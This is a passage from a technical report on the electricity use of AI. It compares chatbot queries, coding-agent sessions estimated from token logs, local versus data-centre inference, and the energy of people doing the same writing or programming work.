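| Figure | Energy | Desktop and monitor time |
|---|---|---|
| Google, accelerators only, best sites | 0.10 Wh | 5 seconds |
| Google, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 13 seconds |
| Microsoft, median ordinary query | 0.31 Wh | 17 seconds |
| OpenAI, "average" query | 0.34 Wh | 18 seconds |
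| Epoch AI, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 32 seconds |
| Microsoft, mean ordinary query | 0.73 Wh | 39 seconds |
| Microsoft, median long query | 3.9 Wh | 3.5 minutes |
| Rhode Island, average GPT-5 query | 18 Wh | 16 minutes |
| Rhode Island, highest GPT-5 figure | 40 Wh | 36 minutes |

Jegham and colleagues cite a report that the average ChatGPT user sent about eight queries a day in April 2025. At 0.34 Wh each, these would use 2.7 Wh, about 1% of what the average US home desktop and its monitor use during their four hours of active use a day. If one of the eight were a long reasoning query at 3.9 Wh, the day's total would rise to 6.3 Wh, which the desktop and monitor use in five to six minutes.

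## What usage logs show about coding agents

Twenty prompts a day to a chatbot use about 7 Wh by OpenAI's figure, while the same number to a coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code by itself, used an estimated 3,000 Wh in one well-documented case. Anthropic has published no energy figures for its models, but its coding agent, Claude Code, records the token count of every model call in a log on the user's computer. Several heavy users have added up the tokens in their logs and estimated how much electricity they took.

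### Why an agent uses so many tokens

At each step, a coding agent's model specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and software on the user's computer carries it out and returns the result. The model retains no data between calls, so each call has to include the whole session so far: instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, and every file opened and test result returned. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) found that Claude Code's context held almost 20,000 tokens before the user had typed anything.

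If a session starts with s tokens of context and each of its n calls adds another a tokens, the model processes this many input tokens in total:

n × s + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per call. A session of 24 calls then processes 756,000 input tokens, and one of 100 calls processes nearly 7 million. The longer session has about four times as many calls but processes about nine times as many tokens, only 119,000 of which are distinct text.

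In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with eight leading models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, mostly because of the extra input. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) at the software company JetBrains found that the median agent call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

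As long as the server keeps the key-value cache, it processes only the new text at each call. Providers call the reused tokens cache reads and the newly processed tokens they store for reuse cache writes. They charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cache reads. When Bai and colleagues broke down the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads made up most of the tokens and were the largest cost at every stage of the work, even though an output token cost at least 50 times as much as a cache-read token.

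Token use is hard to predict. Across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as high. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve results. Accuracy peaked at intermediate token use, and in high-token runs agents often opened and edited the same files again. Experts' ratings of how long a problem would take a person were only weakly related to token use.

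Token use also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Kimi K2 also used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million.

### A median session of 41 Wh

Couch, a software developer, analysed 8,825 model calls, most of them from a month of work with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model. The median session used 592,439 tokens over 24 calls, or about 25,000 per call. Of those calls, 5 were typed messages and 19 were tool results.

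To convert token counts to energy, Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a query with 100,000 input tokens and an answer of ordinary length uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, so Couch assumed that an output token also uses five times as much energy. With token counts in millions, that gives 40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053), or about 390 Wh per million input tokens. Couch also based the other rates on Anthropic's prices.

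| Type of token | Price relative to fresh input | Assumed energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1 | 390 Wh |
| Cache write | 1.25 | 490 Wh |
| Cache read | 0.1 | 39 Wh |
| Output | 5 | 1,950 Wh |

At these rates the median session used 41 Wh. On a median day, with two or three agents running at once for a few hours, Couch's use came to 1,300 Wh.

Couch chose the 100,000-token estimate to be pessimistic. Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token input implies about 200 Wh per million input tokens, which would lower the estimates to 21 Wh for the median session and about 660 Wh for the median day. The lower rate probably suits the median session better, because its calls averaged 25,000 tokens, but the higher rate may suit the daily total, since Couch regularly reached the model's limit of 200,000 tokens. The median day used as much energy as 32 median sessions, which suggests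 that a few long sessions accounted for much of the day's energy use.

Josh You, who wrote the Epoch AI estimate, suggested a check against Anthropic's total computing. If Anthropic's inference used as much electricity per dollar of revenue as Couch's use did, it would draw about 85 MW, based on the company's revenue at the time of about $10 billion a year. Josh You's own estimate was more than 80 MW. The two figures are close enough that an error of a factor of ten is unlikely, but the check can't confirm the rate for any one type of token.

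### Eight weeks and 3.2 billion tokens

Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, did a similar analysis of Claude Code logs from 31 May to 25 July 2026 in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Skeptical Science reposted it from the newsletter The Climate Brink. Over the eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Each prompt averaged 12 calls and nearly 3 million tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads and only 0.4% were output.

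For the conversion to energy, Hausfather relied mainly on a framework from Watershed, a company that sells software for measuring emissions. Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, designed it for companies that need to report the emissions from their use of AI. It has three tiers. A company that knows only what it spent multiplies that by an average for data processing, one with token counts uses standard energy rates, and one whose provider publishes emissions per token uses those. Hausfather used the middle tier:

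electricity = (input tokens × 0.32 Wh per thousand + output tokens × 0.96 Wh per thousand) × 1.10

The factor of 1.10 is the data centre's PUE. The formula has no separate rate for cache reads, although Bistline and colleagues note that cached input uses less energy and that counting it as fresh would overstate the energy agents use. Hausfather assumed that a cache read uses 10% as much energy as fresh input, based on Anthropic's prices, and tested 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits.

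| Energy of a cache read, relative to fresh input | Eight weeks | Cache reads' share of the energy | Average day | Median session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | about 17% | 1.2 kWh | 0.25 kWh |
| 10% | 170 kWh | about 67% | 3.0 kWh | 0.6 kWh |
| 25% | 330 kWh | about 83% | 5.9 kWh | 1.2 kWh |

The shares in the table follow from Hausfather's token counts and Watershed's rates. If the servers had reprocessed every cached token, the same formula would give about 1,100 kWh.

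The central estimate is 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt. (Fast Company Middle East printed it as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too high.) The average prompt used roughly 3,000 times as many tokens as a simple chat exchange, but energy use rose much less because most of the tokens came from the cache.

Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, almost 15 times as much as Couch's, because it involved more work. It had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's. This was partly because Hausfather's large data analyses used many subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job. Hausfather's estimate per million tokens is slightly lower, at about 60 Wh compared with Couch's 69 Wh.

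### How much energy a cache read takes

Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the energy of a cache read in a closed model, and the price is weak evidence of it. Probably no single percentage can be right, because a provider counts a cached token once per call, but the accelerator reads that token's stored keys and values again for every token it writes. A cached token therefore takes far more energy in a call that writes 1,000 tokens than in one that writes 10.

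The calculation from first principles gives a rough minimum for the energy used per cached token. Hausfather's average call wrote about 900 tokens and added about 8,000 new ones. At those averages, a dense 70-billion-parameter model with a cache of 0.33 megabytes per token would need about 0.04 joules of memory traffic and arithmetic for each cached token, or 3% of Watershed's rate for fresh input. The rest of the server and idle power could double that. For such a model, 1% of the fresh-input rate is too low, and 10% is plausible but perhaps a little high. A model with a more compact cache could need less energy.

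Caches also expire. Anthropic's basic price for a cache write covers five minutes of storage, so when a user returns after a longer break, the server may have to process the whole context again. The logs record this reprocessing as cache writes, so both estimates already include it.

### Measured tokens, assumed energy

The token counts are reliable once the analyst removes duplicates. Claude Code may write several log lines for one reply and repeat the full token count on each, so adding up every line would have overstated Hausfather's total by a factor of about 2.2. Couch also removed duplicates, then calculated the tokens' expected cost, which was within a dollar of a separate tool's figure of about $480.

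The energy rates are much less certain. Hausfather applied Couch's rates and those of a tool called claude-carbon to the same tokens, and all the results fell between 70 and 330 kWh. Couch and claude-carbon both infer energy from prices, and all three central estimates put the energy of a cache read at about a tenth of that of fresh input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, as Hausfather calls them.

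Bistline and colleagues derived Watershed's rates from Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt by assuming that such a prompt involves about 500 tokens, a number Google hasn't published. If the true number were 1,000, the rates would halve. But the model behind a typical Gemini prompt may well be smaller than the models programmers choose for hard work, which would make the rates too low for coding agents. Applying the PUE of 1.10 also counts some overhead twice, because Google's figure already includes it.

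Coding agents also use tokens very differently from the hypothetical company in the framework's example. That company sends three input tokens for each output token, while the ratio in Hausfather's logs is about 250 to one. Bistline and colleagues warn that fixed rates per token tend to underestimate the energy used by long contexts and agents.

The choice of method can change an estimate of AI emissions more than tenfold. Bistline reports in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* that one hypothetical company's AI emissions come to 54 tonnes a year using a common benchmark, but 3 to 4 tonnes using the most detailed data.

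Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, estimated energy use starting from the hardware. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 12.7 kW and can process about 48,000 tokens a second with the open model Kimi K3. Allowing for cooling and 75% load, Wickham estimated 0.14 kWh per million tokens, then assumed that other models' energy use per token is proportional to their price. This gave a total of about 1,200 kWh for about 6 billion tokens over 6.3 months.

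Wickham's calculation adjusts for partial load twice. At 75% load, each token takes about 10% more energy than at full load, because the chips draw power even when idle. The calculation raises the full-load power by 10% but also counts only 75% of the tokens. Correcting this gives about 0.10 kWh per million tokens for Kimi K3 and a total of just under 900 kWh.

| Log | Tokens | Estimated electricity | Per million tokens |
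|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Wickham, 6.3 months | 6.0 billion | 1,200 kWh | 200 Wh |
| Wickham, corrected | 6.0 billion | just under 900 kWh | about 145 Wh |

At the corrected rate, Hausfather's tokens would have used about 460 kWh, well above the published range of 70 to 330 kWh. Part of the difference may be real, because Wickham spent the most on Fable 5, a newer and more expensive model. But Hausfather's range mainly reflects uncertainty about cache reads, and the energy used per fresh token on a closed model is also uncertain.

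### Agent sessions in desktop time

An average desktop and monitor use 0.54 kWh in eight hours of active use.

| Agent use | Energy | Desktop and monitor time |
|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 41 Wh | 37 minutes |
| Hausfather, average prompt | 150 Wh | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Hausfather, median session | 600 Wh | 9 hours |
| Couch, median day | 1.3 kWh | 2.4 eight-hour days |
| Hausfather, average day | 3.0 kWh | 5.6 eight-hour days |
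| Hausfather, heaviest day | 11 kWh | over 20 eight-hour days |

For these two users of coding agents, the data centre uses more electricity in a day than the computer on the desk, whereas chatbot prompts use far less. Even Hausfather's lowest estimate, 1.2 kWh a day, is more than twice what the desktop and monitor use in a working day. Couch's case is closer, because the lower of the two Epoch AI rates would bring the median day down to about 1.2 times what the desktop and monitor use.

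Hausfather estimates that a full year of similar use would take 1.1 MWh. The average US home desktop and monitor use about 0.29 MWh a year, including idle time.

### How typical heavy users are

People who publish their usage logs tend to be heavy users. Hausfather expects to be far above most users, and Couch often runs several agents at once. *AI and Energy*, a blog post by another daily user of Claude Code, reports nearly 2 billion tokens and an estimated 100 kWh in one month, slightly more per day than Hausfather. These logs are examples of heavy use, but they are little help in estimating how many people use agents this heavily.

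The JetBrains data are a better guide to how much token use varies among engineers. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 4.3 times as many tokens as the median engineer and 71 times as many as the one at the 10th percentile. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. Another 178 engineers who had recently contributed code used no agents through the company's system.

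JetBrains published only relative figures, so nobody can place Hausfather or Couch on that scale. If Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day matched the 90th percentile, the median engineer would use about 0.7 kWh, a little more than a desktop and monitor use in eight hours, and an engineer at the 10th percentile would use about 42 Wh, as much as the desktop and monitor use in 38 minutes.

It is also hard to estimate someone's agent use from the amount of work they do. In weeks when a JetBrains engineer made twice as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as usual, they used only about 20% more tokens. Token use varied much more than that between engineers, and their roles and teams explained little of the variation.

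Estimates made without logs can be far off. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first assumed that an agent needs about 140 million tokens to do a person's eight-hour workday. The post later cut the figure to about 10 million, based on data from real agent sessions.

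## The same model on a personal computer and in a data centre

An NVIDIA B200 can draw about 1,000 W, nearly twenty times as much as an average desktop in active use, but it can serve many people at once. When Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200, it handled up to 512 chats at the same time, which at that maximum is about 2 W per chat. Multiplying by 1.7, Google's ratio for including host machines, idle capacity and cooling, brings the total to a little over 3 W per chat, a fifth of what the user's monitor draws.

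Someone who runs the same model at home is the machine's only user. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum power draw of 145 W at the wall for a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip, which is more than 40 times the data-centre user's share.

A computer that draws more power can still use less energy if it finishes much sooner. Each B200 user accounts for 2 W, which at 0.151 joules per token gives up to 13 tokens a second, or about 10 words. A 145 W computer would have to write more than 550 tokens a second to use as little energy per token as the data centre, and its memory is far too slow for that with a model of this size.

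### Why memory holds a personal computer back

On a personal computer, each read of the model's active parameters serves only one user. The maximum speed for that user is therefore the memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the chip can read per second) divided by the size of the active parameters in bytes.

Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications list up to 128 GB of memory and 614 GB per second of memory bandwidth for the current M5 Max version. Qwen 3 32B needs about 65 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits in memory, but the chip can read the whole model only 9.4 times a second. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the M5 Max machine draws 145 W, like the M4 Max one, and reaches its full bandwidth, although real software falls slightly short of that.

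| Qwen 3 32B | Tokens per second for each user | Energy per token | Energy for a 627-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max, 16-bit | 9.4 | 15 J | 2.7 Wh |
| M5 Max, 4-bit | 38 | 3.8 J | 0.67 Wh |
| B200 with 512 users, including data-centre overhead | up to 13 | 0.26 J | 0.045 Wh |

The Mac uses about 60 times as much energy as the data centre for the same reply, or 15 times as much with 4-bit parameters, which usually reduce quality slightly.

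Better hardware explains little of this. A B200 can read 8,000 GB per second, 13 times as fast as the M5 Max, at about seven times the power, so with only one user it would have roughly a twofold advantage. The rest of the advantage comes from many users sharing the hardware.

Memory size has also grown faster than memory speed. A dense model that filled the M5 Max's 128 GB would generate fewer than five tokens a second. The largest M5 Ultra version has 512 GB and reads 1,200 GB per second, so a dense model that filled its memory would generate about two. Mixture-of-experts models run much faster than dense models of the same size on such machines because they use only some of their parameters for each token. At 16 bits, Qwen 3 30B A3B uses about 6 GB of its parameters per token, which raises the M5 Max's limit to about 100 tokens a second, provided the software handles the experts efficiently.

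Most laptops have slower memory. *HeteroMosaic* (Jun, Pang and colleagues, 2026) lists 128 GB per second for two current AMD laptop chips and 256 GB per second for a larger one. At 128 GB per second, an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits could generate at most 32 tokens a second.

### Measurements on home computers

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, tested 18 small open models on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range graphics card for home PCs. Each model answered 15 prompts three times while software read the card's power twice a second. The prompts ranged from one-line factual questions to requests for several paragraphs. Some of the results are shown below, for the graphics card alone.

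| Model | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 329 | 0.27 J | 0.03 Wh |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 115 | 1.17 J | 0.10 Wh |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 2.48 J | 0.23 Wh |
| Qwen3.5 4B, reasoning off | 69 | 1.87 J | 0.24 Wh |
| Qwen3.5 4B, reasoning on | 68 | 1.94 J | 1.0 Wh |

The 7B model was half as fast as the 3B model, as expected if memory limits speed. It also used 16 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 32B on a full B200, although it is less than a quarter of the size.

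A small model can use more energy than a larger one. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5 0.8B used seven times as much energy per prompt as it did with reasoning off, and almost three times as much as the 7B model.

The rest of the computer adds to these figures. The 7B model took about seven seconds per prompt. If the rest of the desktop drew 51 W during that time, the total would be about 0.33 Wh, roughly what Microsoft and OpenAI report for an ordinary query to a far larger model.

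Measurements at the wall socket are rarer. Stevens (2024), in *Quickpost*, connected a whole desktop to a power meter to check a podcast's claim that ChatGPT needs 70 Wh to write a 100-word email. The desktop used 0.236 Wh while a local model wrote an email in three seconds. In an earlier run that included starting the software and typing the request, it used 1.17 Wh over 57 seconds. The test covered one prompt on one computer, but its results are consistent with the graphics-card measurements.

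Large models use much more energy on a personal computer than in a data centre. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per query for models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, compared with 1.6 Wh for commercial cloud models. The local models also passed fewer of the tests, which widened the gap to 7.8 to 17.3 Wh per correct answer locally, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 Wh in the cloud. The paper calculated all these figures rather than measuring them. It multiplied response time by a fixed 140 W for the local models and assumed 2 Wh per thousand output tokens for the cloud models, which is close to what Oviedo and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

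### Low-power chips and neural processors

A slow chip can use less energy than a faster one if it draws little enough power. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) compared several small machines with a GPU server. Nvidia's low-power Orin used the least energy, even though it generated tokens more slowly than the server. Running a model on an ordinary processor alone used the most energy because it took so long.

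Many new laptops include a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power chip for AI arithmetic. It helps mainly with prefill, where arithmetic speed is the limit. In tests for *TileFuse* (2026), the NPUs in two AMD laptop chips peaked at 9 and 12 trillion operations a second on large calculations typical of prefill. But on a calculation typical of decoding, with 4-bit parameters, the NPU in one of those chips reached 206 billion operations a second, compared with 216 billion for the built-in graphics and 299 billion for the ordinary processor. Starting each job on the NPU also takes time, which matters more when the jobs are short.

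*Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) reports that the NPU did 6.5 times as much arithmetic per joule as the built-in graphics with 32,000 tokens of context, but this test covered only the attention step. For whole models, Jun and colleagues divided the work between the NPU and the graphics and used up to 45% less energy. An NPU should therefore help most when a laptop reads a long document and writes a short answer. All of these savings are much smaller than the advantage of a full batch in a data centre.

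### Accuracy per joule on a Mac and a B200

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared identical models on local and data-centre hardware. The researchers, from Stanford University and the AI cloud company Together AI, tested more than 20 models small enough to run locally (by their definition, at most 20 billion active parameters). They used about a million questions, mostly real ChatGPT prompts and reasoning problems. Their energy figures cover only the accelerator, which on a Mac means the graphics part of the chip.

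The measure in the title, accuracy per watt, uses average power and so favours slow devices. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B had seven times the accuracy per watt of an M4 Max, but it took ten times as long to answer. It had only twice the accuracy per joule, which accounts for time.

With one request at a time, the B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. A model should be about equally accurate on both machines, so the Mac used roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy per question. That is close to the twofold difference expected from memory bandwidth.

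A real service would process many requests together. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the B200's batch size from 1 to 64, its accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. Combining the two results gives the B200 about 28 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule with Qwen3-8B, and 31 times with GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers suggest that a home computer could get some of this benefit by batching requests from several apps or agents, but they didn't test this.

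However, the Mac's power figures look too high. Dividing the Qwen models' accuracy by their accuracy per watt gives about 350 W for the M4 Max's graphics alone, while Apple gives 145 W for the entire computer. Apple tested a version with less memory than the study's, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. HotHardware's *Apple Mac Studio With M4 Max Review* also puts the machine's power use close to that of a mid-tier gaming laptop. If the true figure was 145 W, the two machines were about equally efficient on Qwen3-8B with one request at a time, and the B200's advantage with 64 requests falls from 28-fold to about 11-fold.

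Another oddity favours the Mac. The B200 has almost 15 times the M4 Max's memory bandwidth, but the study's figures imply that it answered only 1.6 times as fast on Qwen3-8B. Better use of the B200 would probably have widened the gap. The result for requests handled one at a time is therefore unreliable, but the B200's advantage with batched requests is large enough to remain after correcting for the Mac's power.

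In a further test of 245 tasks in which agents used tools over several turns, the M4 Max used two to three times as much energy per task as a server with eight H100s. This was true even though the server was lightly loaded, with each chip drawing about 100 to 195 W compared with a rated maximum of 700 W. The test is only a rough check because the sample is small and the Mac ran compressed versions of the models.

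### Does sending easy questions to a local model save energy?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries to estimate how much energy could be saved by running small models on personal computers. In the baseline, a large model, Qwen3-235B, answered every query on an H200 in batches of 16. In the alternative, a router sent each query that a small model could answer correctly to one of four models on an M4 Max, and the rest to the large model. A perfect router would send 80.7% of queries to the small models and cut energy use by 80.4%. A router that was right 80% of the time would save 64%, and one that was right 60% of the time would save 48%.

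These savings are hard to reconcile with the study's measurements. If the 19.3% of queries that stay in the cloud each use an average amount of energy, they account for nearly all of the 19.6% of energy use that remains. Each local answer would then use less than half a percent of the energy of a cloud answer. But by the study's figures, Qwen3-8B on the M4 Max uses about 15,000 joules per question, so a cloud answer would need about 4 million joules, or more than 1 kWh. The simulation may have left out most of the electricity that the local machines use. In that case, it shows how much work data centres could avoid, but not how much total energy use would fall.

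The researchers say the saving comes mainly from using smaller models, not from more efficient hardware. Other measurements allow a rough test of this. The table gives GPU energy only, and the first two rows are for hard science problems.

| Model and place | Energy per output token |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B on B200s, large batches | 0.4 J |
| 8-billion-parameter model on a B200, large batches | about 0.11 J |
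| Qwen2.5 7B on an RTX 4060 Ti, one user | 2.5 J |

Chung and colleagues measured the first figure. The second is an estimate made by dividing their 0.312 joules for Qwen 3 32B by 2.7 to 3.0, the factor between 32- and 8-billion-parameter models in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The third is from Zähl and colleagues.

On these figures, switching to the smaller model within the data centre saves about 70% of the energy per token. Running that small model on a home computer takes more than 20 times as much energy per token as running it in the data centre, and about six times as much as running the large model there.

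Local models compare better on energy with cloud services that run smaller batches. At the upper end of the three- to fivefold range that Chung and colleagues found, a lightly loaded service might use up to 2 joules per token for the large model. An M5 Max running an 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits could in theory use about 0.95 joules per token. Sending easy questions to that machine would save energy if the cloud service were lightly loaded, but not if it were busy, even counting the data centre's overhead. Very small models can also be competitive on energy. Qwen2.5 0.5B used only 0.27 joules per token on the home graphics card, although it can answer far fewer questions well.

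The share of questions that small models can handle is also uncertain. The study's most optimistic figure, 88.7%, assumes that someone always picks the right model from more than 20. The best single model handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best one in 2023. For chat prompts, a local answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the large model's, so any bias in the judge affects the result. Small models did much worse on hard material. Only 41% of the reasoning problems in architecture and engineering were solved by even one of them.

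Nearly all the questions were also single-turn, with no prompt longer than 32,000 characters. In a long conversation, a question that looks easy may depend on everything before it, and a local model would have to process all that text before answering.

To save electricity, a service should usually send easy questions to a small model in the same data centre. GPT-5's router already does something similar. Local models have other advantages, such as privacy and offline use, and they can reduce the load on data centres that are short of power. But they move the electricity use to people's homes, and an agent left running there all day could use more electricity in total.

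## The same job done by a person, a conventional program or a model

Whether a model saves electricity depends on what would otherwise do the job. Without a model, a person at a computer would usually write a page of text, a short program would sort a list, and a simulation on a supercomputer would forecast the weather. A model can use around a million times as much energy as the alternative, or one ten-thousandth as much, depending on the job and on what the comparison counts.

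### Writing a page

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison with people in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*. They assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. They then assigned the writer 50 minutes of an average person's emissions, which are about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in the US.

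Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams of CO2 equivalent per query. They took 0.38 grams from an informal online estimate and added 1.84 grams for training, assuming that OpenAI retrained GPT-3 from scratch every month and answered 10 million queries a day. Their estimate for the open model BLOOM was 1.6 grams per query. They also estimated that a US resident emits 1,400 grams while writing a page and a resident of India emits 180 grams, and concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page. Those ratios imply about 1 to 1.4 grams per page for AI, so they must have counted a query as more than one page.

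For illustration, the ratio ranged from 310 to 2,900. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that a project takes an illustrator 3.2 hours by dividing the average project price ($200) by an hourly rate of $62.50. They based their energy figure for the image generator Midjourney on a remark by its chief executive that an image might take 5, 10 or 50 quadrillion operations. They used 50 quadrillion, which gave 4.5 Wh per image.

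*The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*, a 2024 Communications of the ACM blog post by the computer scientist Carlos Baquero, makes a similar comparison in electricity. At 4 joules per token, a 65-billion-parameter model uses 0.37 Wh to write 250 words. Baquero divides annual US electricity use per person, 12,500 kWh, by the hours in a working year. This gives 6 kWh for the hour a person takes to write the same 250 words, 16,000 times as much as the model uses.

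*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a US resident uses 0.85 kWh to write a 500-word page, 44 times the 19.5 Wh it estimates for Llama 3 70B. The human figure counts only home electricity, averaged over every hour of the year.

These studies differ mainly in what they count as the writer's energy. The table applies each way of counting to a 250-word page written at 300 words an hour and compares the result with a 0.3 Wh chatbot reply.

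| What counts as the writer's energy | Per hour | Per page | Multiple of a 0.3 Wh reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra power of a desktop in active use instead of idle | 17 Wh | 14 Wh | 47 |
| Desktop and monitor in active use | 67 Wh | 56 Wh | 190 |
| The writer's body | 120 Wh | 100 Wh | 330 |
| Home electricity, spread over all hours | 510 Wh | 420 Wh | 1,400 |
| All US electricity per person, spread over all hours | 1,400 Wh | 1,200 Wh | 4,000 |
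| All US electricity per person, working hours only | 6,000 Wh | 5,000 Wh | 17,000 |
| All US primary energy per person, spread over all hours | 10,000 Wh | 8,400 Wh | 28,000 |

### Should a person's whole footprint count?

VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reported that when a draft of the Tomlinson paper appeared, researchers argued over how to account for climate, society and technology together. Ren and colleagues argue that environmental accounts should cover a worker's whole life, just as a salary pays for more than the calories the worker burns while typing.

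This analogy is flawed because the writer's home still needs heating after the work and the pay stop. If a model writes the page, the data centre uses another 0.3 Wh and the writer's household uses about as much energy as before. Commuting and office lighting could fall if a whole job disappeared, but Ren and colleagues themselves think that models are unlikely to simply replace people.

The wide count also makes the result depend on how rich the writer's country is. For the same page and model, the ratio that Ren and colleagues calculate is 44 in the US and 3.4 in India, because Indian homes use much less electricity.

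By contrast, Ren and colleagues' estimate for the model is far too high for a busy service. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that an ordinary reply from Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, uses 0.09 Wh. A 500-word page is about twice as long, so it should use roughly 0.2 Wh, a hundredth of the 19.5 Wh that Ren and colleagues assume. With that correction, even their narrower count of home electricity would give a person-to-model ratio in the thousands.

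The most defensible electricity comparison is between the model and the computer time it saves. Tomlinson and colleagues also made this comparison, using 75 W for a laptop and 200 W for a desktop, which gave 27 and 72 grams of CO2e per page. With the current averages of 14 W for a laptop and 67 W for a desktop and monitor, their method gives about 5 and 24 grams. Both exceed their figure of 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, but if one query produces one page, the laptop figure is only about twice as high.

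### What an early finish saves

A person who writes a page unaided uses 56 Wh at an average desktop and monitor. Someone who spends one minute writing a prompt and another reading the model's reply uses 2.2 Wh at the desk and 0.3 Wh in the data centre, so writing the page unaided takes about 22 times as much energy. If they then spend 20 minutes checking and rewriting the text, their total rises from 2.5 Wh to about 25 Wh, and writing unaided takes only a little over twice as much. The model's 0.3 Wh is a small part of both totals.

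All of this assumes that the person turns the computer off when the page is done. If the desktop instead sits idle with its monitor on, finishing early reduces power use by only 17 W. A 0.3 Wh prompt then has to save about a minute of work to break even, and can save at most 14 Wh on the whole page. The saving may be smaller still for light work such as typing, so someone who writes letters on a computer that stays on all day may save almost no electricity by using a chatbot.

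Neither study establishes whether the AI's page is as good as a person's. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's writing is adequate and leave out revision because human drafts need it too. Ren and colleagues don't account for differences in quality. An hour of corrections can cancel the savings from a fast draft, so a fair test needs a job with a clear standard of success.

### Fixing a program

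Programming allows a closer comparison, because tests can show whether the code works. The results are also less favourable to AI. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by its author in which programming with a language model probably emitted about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual development of comparable programs. This figure is rough because, according to the paper, tools for estimating these emissions are very limited, particularly for spreading training emissions over individual queries.

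*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) gives more recent estimates for SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems that people have already solved. It estimates energy from the tokens each model used. The shares of problems solved in the table are calculated from the paper's carbon figures per attempt and per solved problem. The last two columns compare each solved problem with a person's time at a desktop.

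| Model | Energy per attempt | Problems solved | Energy per solved problem | Break-even time if the desktop is then turned off | Break-even time if it stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 Wh | 25% | 9 Wh | 8 minutes | 32 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 29 Wh | 81% | 36 Wh | 32 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 Wh | 69% | 61 Wh | 54 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |

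An agent running GPT-5.3-codex therefore saves electricity if it spares a programmer more than about half an hour of work and the programmer turns the computer off. Many software problems take a person longer than that, though many small ones take less time.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-mini, uses the least energy per success only without counting the time a person spends rejecting its failed solutions. It fails about three times for each success. If rejecting a bad solution takes ten minutes at the desk, the failures add 33 Wh to each success, for a total of 43 Wh. GPT-5.3-codex has fewer than one failure for every four successes, and its total is about 39 Wh.

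The paper's carbon figures are harder to use because they imply about 50 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, roughly an eighth of the US average that Ren and colleagues give. They would be much too low for an agent running on typical American electricity.

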